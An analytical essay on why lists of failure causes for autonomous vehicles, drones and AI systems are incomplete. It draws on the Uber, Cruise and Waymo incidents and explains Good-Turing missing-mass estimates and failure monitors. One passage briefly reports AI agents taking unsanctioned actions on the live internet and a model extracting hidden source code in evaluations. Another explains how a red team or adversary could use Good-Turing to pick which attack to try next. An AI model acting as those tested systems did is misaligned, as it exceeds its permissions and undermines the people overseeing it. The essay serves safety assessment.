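Whenever the software changed its classification of the pedestrian, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it never calculated her steady path across the road. With 1.2 seconds left before impact, avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed the software to use. The software then delayed braking for one second, as Uber had designed it to do to avoid sudden braking for false alarms. The car was still travelling at 39 mph when it hit her.

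The system reported no sensor or system failure on that trip. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone, and it listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. The operator's part would count as human error on the Pentagon's list, but no specific entry fits the software's part.

A list of causes could have included this one, because Uber's staff knew about jaywalkers. The company trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies that stepped into the road away from crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers while testing. The NTSB nevertheless found that the design did not account for jaywalking pedestrians, so the cause belongs under faulty specifications, not unanticipated situations.

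Still, a test for jaywalkers might have missed the problem. The software could predict a path across the road for a person it had continuously classified as a pedestrian, so it might have passed a test with a dummy walking alone in daylight. To reveal the problem, the test needed something whose classification kept changing, such as a person with a bicycle.

Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history and to treat crossing the road as a possible goal for pedestrians. In the company's own simulation, the new version braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided the crash. This is good evidence that Uber fixed this cause, but Uber already knew the scenario when it made the fix.

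### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her and stopped. It then pulled over towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical cause. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent concluded that the car correctly detected and tracked both the woman and the other vehicle before the impact. The car then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so it pulled over. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports two more errors. The software briefly detected the woman's feet and lower legs in side camera footage but did not classify or track her. The car also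 failed to recognise that it was already in the lane next to the kerb. Exponent found nothing wrong with the sensors or the maintenance.

Nearly all of this comes from one investigation that Cruise paid for. The public version of Exponent's analysis is redacted, as Koopman (2024) notes in his own study of the crash, so outsiders can't check every step.

Exponent thought the car could not have predicted the accident, according to Fox Business. That is plausible for the first impact, since few people would list "another driver throws a pedestrian in front of the car" as a hazard. But an analyst can describe the hazard that led to the dragging, "the car moves off after a collision while someone is underneath it", without knowing how the person got there. STPA, which examines commands instead of parts, would lead an analyst to ask when the command to pull over could be dangerous. Testers could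 then have put a dummy under the car and simulated impacts from different directions.

Even a list that included the hazard would not have included every way it could occur. The dragging involved a misjudged impact, a person outside the lidar's view, an unclassified pair of legs and a position error. An ordinary list could contain all four as separate rows, and nobody might test them together. A list of 30 conditions has 27,405 possible groups of four.

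### San Francisco, 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many traffic signals. Waymo's driverless cars began to stop at intersections and block the street. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) said that failed traffic lights should be routine for such cars.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars treat dark traffic signals as four-way stops and crossed more than 7,000 of them on the day of the outage. A car would sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it was safe to go. This procedure had worked in smaller outages, but this time so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some waited in the road for a reply.

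Some invented numbers show how a procedure can work well and then suddenly fail. Suppose that 70 remote workers each answer a request in 30 seconds, so that together they can handle 140 a minute. At 120 requests a minute, hardly anyone waits. At 160, the queue grows by 20 cars a minute, and after 20 minutes there are 400 cars waiting and the last one will wait almost three minutes. The only difference is a one-third increase in requests. (Waymo does have about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco, a local news site, but it has not published its request rates.)

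The city's transport agency gives the scale in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Waymo had 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and they had 1,593 stoppages of more than two minutes. About 96% ended when the car drove on by itself. The rest needed someone to move the car. One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and emergency dispatchers spent more than two and a half hours on calls to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. (SFCTA, the county transportation authority, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, apparently counting stoppages as cars.)

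Waymo had anticipated the category "traffic signal without power" and designed for it, but a tester could have sent one car through a thousand dark intersections without discovering the backlog. The backlog occurred because hundreds of cars relied on the same few people, much as the delivery drone's receiver and camera relied on one power regulator. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that it looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. According to a Stanford CIS commentary, some robotaxis were blocking others, which is hard to resolve for a system that treats each car as independent.

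An analyst might have been able to list that cause in advance. SFMTA argues that widespread outages and earthquakes are foreseeable, and there had been a warning in June 2025, when dispatchers made five calls to Waymo's hotline during an emergency, totaling 38 minutes, without getting an effective response. ISO 21448 also covers remote assistance that can affect a vehicle's decisions, so an analysis under the standard could have included the remote workers. But Waymo had set up the confirmation requests early in its deployment, when it had fewer cars. A list that is adequate for a small fleet can become inadequate as the fleet grows, even if the cars and roads stay the same.

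Weapons could have the same problem. The Department of Defense requires an autonomous weapon to end an engagement or obtain more input from an operator if it cannot complete the engagement within its limits of time and place. Asking for help is a sensible response to an unlisted cause, since the weapon doesn't have to identify what went wrong. But if one jammer affects 200 drones and all of them ask the same five operators for input, the response will fail because the operators can't handle that many requests at once.

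### Would a better list have been enough?

A sceptic could object that the developers in these three accidents perhaps only needed better lists, since somebody could have described jaywalking, a person under the car and a rush of requests for help beforehand.

This is partly right, because companies have an incentive to call a failure unforeseeable when they didn't look for it. But a fair comparison would also count the conditions that looked equally worrying beforehand, most of which never caused an accident. In each case, testers working from the broad description would also have found it hard to decide exactly what to try. Better analysis would have reduced the number of unlisted causes, but it would not have shown that none remained.

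Adding an "other" category makes any list of causes logically complete, and the Pentagon's "unanticipated situations" can serve the same purpose. Such a category is useful for keeping records, because analysts can't quietly drop the failures that puzzle them. But it doesn't identify a cause that testers could induce or designers could fix. Analysts can still count these failures after they happen and estimate how common they are.

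Classifying faults by their attributes is complete in a more informative way. Every fault fits one side of a pair such as inside or outside the system, so an analyst can classify even a failure that nobody imagined.

But the classes are too broad to replace a list of conditions. Uber's rule for discarding an object's history and Cruise's misclassified collision would probably have the same values for all eight of Avižienis and colleagues' attributes, because both were non-malicious, permanent software faults that arose during development, yet a test for one would not have found the other. The pairs are also complete only once someone decides where the system ends. Waymo's remote assistants are outside the car but inside the service, so analysts could classify the backlog as external or internal.

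Defenders of machine learning can object that lists of causes are also incomplete for hand-written software. The spacecraft that shut down its engines too early followed its written requirements, and some of the worst mistakes in Tempe were design rules about braking and tracking. Premises 1, 3 and 4 apply to any complex system in an open environment. The defenders are right that unlisted causes are not unique to learned components.

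Any list of causes for hand-written software is also incomplete, but engineers have more ways to extend it before an accident. A reviewer can read a written rule such as "discard the history when the classification changes" and ask what happens if the classification changes every second. Engineers can study a learned classifier's behaviour, and sometimes its internal workings, but it has no written rules to review one by one. When they repair a fault, they can usually work out what else depends on a written rule, but not what else retraining will change.

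The best-supported objection is that newer, more general models handle more unfamiliar inputs. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues tested CLIP, a model trained on 400 million pictures and their captions. It reduced the drop in accuracy between ImageNet and several differently collected sets of pictures by up to 75%. Models have improved a great deal since, and a car with a better general understanding of blackouts might have needed fewer confirmations in San Francisco.

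Such improvements can make unlisted failures much rarer, which may matter more to a user than whether the list is complete, but they don't add the missing causes to the list. Reducing a drop by 75% still leaves a quarter of it, and if the failure rate fell by three-quarters while the fleet grew fourfold, the number of failures would stay the same. Developers also tend to give better models harder and less restricted work. The agents that took unsanctioned actions on the live internet in AISI's test, and the model that extracted hidden source code in METR's, failed in ways that required more skill than weaker models have. A list based on weaker models' failures would probably not have included these.

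## Estimating the chance of a cause not yet seen

An incomplete list of causes can still be good enough if the missing ones seldom lead to failures. The sum of failure rates by condition, introduced earlier, includes a residual term for whatever the list leaves out. Engineers can estimate that term from the failures they have already recorded. If the last hundred failures all repeated old patterns, the next one probably will too, but it could easily be new if half of them were unlike anything before.

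Statisticians use the term "missing mass" for the total probability of all the categories that have not yet appeared in a sample. Here, it is the chance that the next failure will have a cause not yet seen.

### The Good-Turing estimate

Alan Turing developed a way to estimate the missing mass while breaking the German navy's Enigma codes. Part of each key was a three-letter sequence that somebody picked from a book, and people tended to pick the same ones, such as the entry at the top of a page where the binding was creased. Turing wanted to know the chance that the next sequence had been used before. His colleague I. J. Good published the method in 1953, as McAllester and Schapire recount in *On the Convergence Rate of Good-Turing Estimators*.

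The estimated chance that the next failure will be of a new kind is the number of kinds that have occurred exactly once, divided by the total number of failures. Suppose a fleet of delivery drones has had 400 failures in 2 million flight hours, and 12 kinds of failure have each occurred once. The estimate is then 12/400, or 3%. The fleet has 200 failures per million hours, so about 6 of those should be of a new kind.

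To see why this works, suppose we remove one failure from the record. Its cause is missing from the other 399 only if that cause occurred once. Repeating this for every failure shows that 12 of the 400 would have had a new cause.

The algebra gives nearly the same answer. Let p be the probability that a failure is of a certain kind, and n the number of failures:

1. The kind is absent from all n failures with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The expected missing mass is therefore the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ over all kinds.
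2. The kind occurs exactly once with probability np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding these up gives the expected number of kinds that occur once, and dividing by n leaves the sum of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.
3. The two sums differ only by a factor of 1 − p in each term, which is close to 1 for a rare kind.

On average the estimate is slightly too high, but by no more than 1/n, or a quarter of a percentage point here.

We can use the same number to estimate how much repairs could reduce the failure rate. If engineers fixed every kind of failure in the record without adding new faults, the rate would fall from 200 to about 6 per million hours.

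### How uncertain the estimate is

Being right on average doesn't make an estimate accurate in a particular case. McAllester and Schapire proved an upper limit that holds with probability 1 − δ (delta), however many kinds there are and however common each one is:

missing mass ≤ estimate + (2√2 + √3) × √(ln(3/δ) / n)

For 400 failures and 95% confidence, the second term is 0.46, so the limit is 49%, or 98 failures per million hours, which is 16 times the estimate. Shrinking the second term to 0.03 would require about 95,000 failures, which would take the fleet more than 470 million flight hours at its present rate. The two-sided bound is even looser. With 400 failures, its margin of error is more than 100 percentage points, so it doesn't rule out any possible value.

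The true error is probably much smaller. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) shows that the mean squared error of the Good-Turing estimate is at most about 0.617/n, even for the least favourable mix of kinds. For 400 failures, that is a typical error of 3.9 percentage points. Chebyshev's inequality limits how often an error can be much larger than its typical size. It gives a 95% upper limit of about 21%, which is less than half of 49% but still seven times the estimate.

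A simpler and better test is for the operator to write the list of kinds using only the first 200 failures, freeze it, and count how many of the next 200 don't fit. If ten don't fit, the share is 5%, with a 95% interval of about 2% to 9%. The full record of 400 failures contains every kind on the frozen list and possibly more, so the upper limit of 9% applies to it too. The coders should write the decision rules before they read the second half, so that they don't stretch an old category to fit a new failure.

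Freezing the list also helps when no kind has occurred exactly once, because the Good-Turing estimate is then zero, which is almost certainly too low. If the next 300 failures all fit the frozen list, the rule of three puts the missing mass below 1%. An estimate that is reliably close to the true value in percentage terms requires some assumption about the mix of kinds. According to *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014), no method can give such an estimate for every possible mix, even with unlimited data.

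### Merging and splitting the same failures

All of these figures depend on what counts as a kind. Suppose five of the 12 kinds that occurred once are landings on a trampoline, a paddling pool, a washing line, a sleeping dog and a kite. An analyst could merge them into one kind, "object on the landing spot", that occurred five times. Another analyst could split 40 failures filed under "camera misreads the ground" by weather, height and surface, creating 18 more kinds that occurred once.

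| How the analyst divides the 400 failures | Kinds that occurred once | Chance that the next failure is new | New kinds per million hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category, "failure" | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Landing objects merged | 7 | 1.75% | 3.5 |
| Original categories | 12 | 3% | 6 |
| Camera failures split | 30 | 7.5% | 15 |
| Every failure in its own category | 400 | 100% | 200 |

The rows are all valid, but each gives the chance of a different event. A figure of 3% therefore means little without the categories used to calculate it. A company could also lower its reported figure by merging a few categories after seeing the data.

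*Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the Good-Turing estimate to data without categories. A failure counts as new if no earlier failure lies within a chosen distance of it, measured, for example, by differences in speed, light level and wind. This avoids arguments about how to label failures, but the analyst still has to choose the distance.

For safety work, the most useful rule is probably to treat two failures as the same kind if one repair would have prevented both. Under that rule, the trampoline and the dog count as one kind if better detection of the landing spot would have prevented both failures. The estimate then describes how often engineers will face a problem they haven't already solved.

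When coders record several causes for one failure, the estimate is the expected number of new causes in the next failure, not a probability. *A Good-Turing estimator for feature allocation models* (2019) covers observations that each have several features. If 12 causes each occurred exactly once in 400 failures, the next failure would involve an average of 0.03 new causes. The estimate could exceed 1 for a system whose failures each involved many new causes.

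### Two teams reading the same records

Good-Turing assumes that the coders recognised every kind of failure in the record. Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to count animals, can check this assumption. To count fish, for example, biologists mark and release one catch, then see what share of a second catch has marks.

Two teams can search the same failure logs without talking to each other, then use the overlap between their lists to estimate the total number of kinds of cause, as was done earlier for hazard lists and incident databases. If team A finds 60 kinds, team B finds 50 and 40 are on both lists, the estimated total is 60 × 50/40 = 75. The teams found 70 between them, so they missed about five.

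The result is a number of kinds and not a failure rate, and it covers only failures that have already happened. It can also be badly wrong even if the teams never share a word. Suppose the logs contain 100 kinds, of which 50 are easy to spot and 50 are hard. Each team has a 90% chance of finding an easy kind and a 10% chance of finding a hard one:

1. Each team finds 45 easy kinds and 5 hard ones, or 50 in all.
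2. Both teams find 50 × 0.9² = 40.5 of the easy kinds and 50 × 0.1² = 0.5 of the hard ones, so about 41 are on both lists.
3. The estimated total is 50 × 50/41, or about 61. The teams together have found 59, so they seem to have missed only two.

They have actually missed 41. The large overlap came from the easy kinds and did not show how many of the hard ones both teams had missed. Knight and Leveson's programmers made the same mistakes on the same difficult inputs for a similar reason. If the logs don't record something, such as a person outside the view of every sensor, neither team can find it, and a third couldn't either.

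The estimated total can also be too high. If team A concentrates on hardware and team B on software, few kinds of failure will be on both lists, and the estimate will be inflated. An organiser can check for both problems by planting known failures in the logs. If the teams find 18 of 20 obvious ones but only 4 of 20 subtle ones, the organiser should estimate the totals for the two groups separately.

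### Koopman's heavy-tail argument

Developers often improve self-driving cars by driving them until something goes wrong, fixing the problem and driving on. Koopman (2018), in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, argues that this may achieve almost nothing if there are enough rare problems. He compares two cars that each drive a billion test miles and meet an unsafe "surprise" once per million miles. The last two rows of the table add the Good-Turing figures.

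| | Light tail | Heavy tail |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of surprise | 100 | 100,000 |
| Miles between occurrences of any one kind | 100 million | 100 billion |
| Surprises in a billion miles | About 1,000 | About 1,000 |
| Share of kinds that occur | Nearly all, about ten times each | About 1% |
| Miles between surprises after perfect fixes | Probably no surprises left | 1.01 million |
| Kinds that occur exactly once | Probably none | About 990 |
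| Chance that the next surprise is new | Close to 0% | About 99% |

The second developer has fixed about a thousand problems for a 1% improvement. Before the fixes, the two cars had the same failure rate, so a regulator who saw only that rate could not have told them apart. The cars differed in how many kinds of failure had occurred only once, which is a good reason to report that number along with the mileage.

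Koopman made up these numbers, and he put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide about the real world. The IBM data described earlier suggest something in between, with a few defects causing most of the failures and many others each causing failures only very rarely. If cars are similar, the heavy tail will matter most after developers have fixed the common problems.

The comparison also assumes that each fix removes only one kind of surprise. If each fix removed 50 related kinds, a thousand fixes could remove half of the 100,000, and the distance between surprises would double to 2 million miles. More general models may well achieve something like this. But some fixes don't work at all. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman cites a March 2026 Wired report about a school district that tried unsuccessfully to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school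 buses. He suspects that problems like this come from end-to-end learning, in which one trained model does most of the driving, but says the cause is still unclear.

In the same article, Koopman calls anything under-represented in the training data an edge case, even if people see it every day. By that definition, every mistake by a car without an equipment defect is an edge case. The definition is a fair reply to companies that use "edge case" as an excuse, but it is too broad for measuring how many new problems remain, because it would count both the first and the hundredth failure at a school bus.

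### Surprises as a safety indicator

*Surprise Metrics (Metrics Episode 12)* (2020), a post on Koopman's blog, defines a surprise more narrowly, as a gap in the requirements or something in the environment that the designers didn't know about. If they knew what the car should do but built it wrongly, the failure is an ordinary defect. Somebody therefore has to analyse each incident before counting it as a surprise, and a raw count of disengagements is not enough.

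UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, gives such counts a formal use. Developers write a safety case, which Koopman (2021) divides into claims ("the system avoids pedestrians"), arguments for them and evidence. They attach safety performance indicators to the claims. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (2021) defines an indicator as a measured value with a threshold that a claim depends on. Crossing the threshold is evidence that the claim is false, even if nobody has been hurt.

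One type of indicator measures how often the system encounters something unexpected. *Safety Performance Indicator (SPI) metrics (Metrics Episode 14)* (2020) gives examples such as how often the software classifies an object with low confidence and how often an object "flickers" between classifications. If Uber had counted these flickers in its test drives before the fatal crash in Tempe, it might have found the problem in time.

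The drone operator could use an indicator like this. Suppose it claims in its safety case that unlisted causes produce no more than 10 failures per million hours, and its fleet flies 500,000 hours a quarter. At the claimed limit, a quarter would average five such failures. The operator decides to investigate whenever a quarter has ten or more. If the true rate is at the limit, chance alone will trigger an investigation in about 3% of quarters. If the rate has doubled to 20 per million hours, only 54% of quarters will trigger one. A lower threshold would detect more real increases but cause more false alarms.

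Surprises can become more frequent because an update made the system worse or the world changed, and less frequent because the system improved or people stopped looking. A company that investigates only crashes will record fewer surprises than one that also studies near misses and odd but harmless behaviour. The indicator therefore needs its own measure of exposure, such as the hours of logs people reviewed.

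### Finding new categories automatically

Few companies can pay people to read every log. Gupta, Ciftci and Bansal (2025), in *Unsupervised Discovery of Failure Taxonomies from Deployment Logs*, use AI models to produce categories without giving them a list to start from:

1. Software selects the frames around each failure in which the scene changes noticeably.
2. A model that can interpret images, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes an explanation of each failure.
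3. A language model, o4-mini, groups the explanations several times from differently worded instructions, then merges the results into one set of categories.
4. The language model assigns each failure to a category and flags those that fit none.

The method was tested on 100 videos of simulated kitchen robots, which experts had already sorted into eight kinds of failure. A language model judged that 76% of the method's explanations matched the experts' reasons, compared with 57% on 30 videos of real robots. The merged categories covered all eight of the experts' kinds, while single attempts covered 90% on average. When the system assigned failures to its categories, its F1 score, which combines the share of labels that are right with the share of true cases found, was 86%. A simpler method based on similar wording scored 32%.

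This shows that the method can rediscover kinds of failure that experts already know, which is a different task from finding ones they don't. Its categories also helped with repairs. For an indoor robot that often hit things, the method identified groups of failures involving features such as thin protruding objects and featureless walls. Gupta and colleagues collected 40,000 extra training samples in places with those features, and the failure rate fell from 46% to 18%. The same number of samples from all over the building reduced it only to 34%.

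Failures that fit no category are the most useful for estimating missing mass, because an operator could track how often they appear. But Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that no single set of categories is correct and that the models can write plausible but wrong explanations. Merging several sets of categories into one also tends to combine rare kinds of failure, which lowers the Good-Turing estimate. An operator should therefore settle on the categories before comparing one month with the next, and have people read a sample of both flagged and unflagged failures.

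Companies are building similar tools. Mobileye's *Diagnosing the long tail* (2026) describes a system that identifies rare driving failures and produces training material aimed at them, though this is the company's account of its own product.

### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

Noticing an unfamiliar situation before it causes a failure would be better still. Gupta and colleagues tested several monitors that check camera images and warn of trouble. They used driving videos and an indoor robot, first in familiar conditions and then with a different set of videos for the driving tests and a different building for the robot.

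They report F1 scores. The table instead gives the number of errors (missed failures and false alarms) per correct warning, so lower is better. With the usual definition of F1, this number is 2/F1 − 2.

| Monitor | Driving, familiar | Driving, unfamiliar | Robot, familiar | Robot, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model that knows the discovered failure categories | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Same model without the categories | 1.7 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
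| Language model that flags unusual scenes | 14 | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Classifier trained on labelled failures | 1.1 | 5.9 | 0.5 | 6.9 |

The trained classifiers did well in familiar conditions and badly in unfamiliar ones, where a monitor matters most. Using the categories helped in all four tests, but in the unfamiliar building even the best monitor made two errors for every correct warning. The monitor that flagged unusual scenes did poorly, probably because many unusual scenes are harmless and many crashes begin in ordinary ones. In the driving test, the best monitor warned 0.6 seconds ahead on average, in which time a car at 60 km/h travels about ten metres.

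False alarms would be a bigger problem in service than in testing, because failures and unfamiliar scenes are much rarer there than in a test set. Suppose a detector catches 90% of unfamiliar scenes and wrongly flags 1% of familiar ones. If one scene in 10,000 is unfamiliar, a million scenes contain 100 unfamiliar ones. The detector catches 90 of them but also raises about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. A car that stopped or called a remote worker at each alarm would be nearly useless.

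The scenes a detector misses are also unlikely to be a random sample. Koopman describes a car trained on dry and wet roads. A flooded road is far from both and fairly easy to flag as unfamiliar, but a damp one lies between them, and the car may treat it as dry. A new combination of familiar things is harder still to flag. If a pedestrian rests a hand on the pole of a stop sign, the car should stop, wait for them to cross and then drive on. If a construction worker is holding the pole, the car should stay stopped until the worker turns the sign. The person, the pole and the sign are all familiar, so a detector of unfamiliar objects would flag nothing.

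### What remains when the assumptions fail

The Good-Turing estimate treats failures as independent draws from a fixed mix of causes. Real systems can violate this assumption when they move to new places, operate in storms, receive updates or, sometimes, face attackers. In each case, a narrower claim usually still holds.

When an operator moves to new conditions, it can sometimes reweight the old data. Suppose that nine of the drones' 12 once-only failures happened in 500,000 hours of night flying and three in 1.5 million hours by day. New kinds of failure would then occur about 18 times per million hours at night and twice per million by day. A customer who flies only at night should expect the night rate, which is three times the fleet average. But if the drones have never flown in snow, the operator can't use their record to set an upper limit on the rate of new kinds of failure there.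 It can still describe the old conditions, start with a few drones, and count new kinds of failure from the first snowy flight.

Failures across a fleet are often not independent. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) gives examples of events that could affect many cars at once, including blizzards, leap seconds and Halloween costumes. If one storm causes the same new failure in 30 drones, that kind of failure looks familiar because it has occurred 30 times, even though it has appeared in only one storm. The operator should therefore count episodes instead of individual failures. Suppose the 400 failures came from 150 episodes, and 30 kinds occurred in only one episode each. The estimate is then that new kinds appear in 30/150, or 20%, of episodes, which is 15 episodes per million hours rather than 6. This estimate is sound if the episodes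 are independent. It does not show how many drones the next episode will affect, and a large fleet could suffer many losses before anyone could write a fix.

After a software update, past failures are a less reliable guide to future ones. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* warns that regular updates change how a car fails, so testing against a fixed set of scenarios gives false confidence. Engineers can replay the old failures on the new version and report which ones it still has. The only direct evidence about new kinds of failure comes from flights since the update. If the drones have flown 50,000 hours since then without a new kind of failure, the upper limit on the rate of such failures is 60 per million hours, ten times the estimate from the old version. To claim a lower limit, the operator has to argue that the update left most of the behaviour unchanged.

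The estimate is least reliable when an opponent is looking for unlisted causes. A weakness that would cause a failure by accident once in a century can cause one every day after an enemy finds it, so its share of past failures doesn't predict its future share. An enemy could even use Good-Turing to guide the search. *Optimal discovery with probabilistic expert advice* (2012) uses it to choose which of several sources to try next, based on the estimated chance that each will produce something new. Suppose 50 trials of radio attacks have produced five kinds of failure that each occurred exactly once, and 50 trials of altered landing markers have produced one. The chance that the next trial produces a new kind of failure is then about 10% for radio attacks and 2% for markers, so a red team or an enemy would do better to continue with radio attacks.

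The red team can still report its effort per success, as described earlier. If it found five new kinds of failure in the first ten days and only one in the next 50, that would be evidence that finding new kinds is taking more effort, at least for a similar team trying similar attacks.
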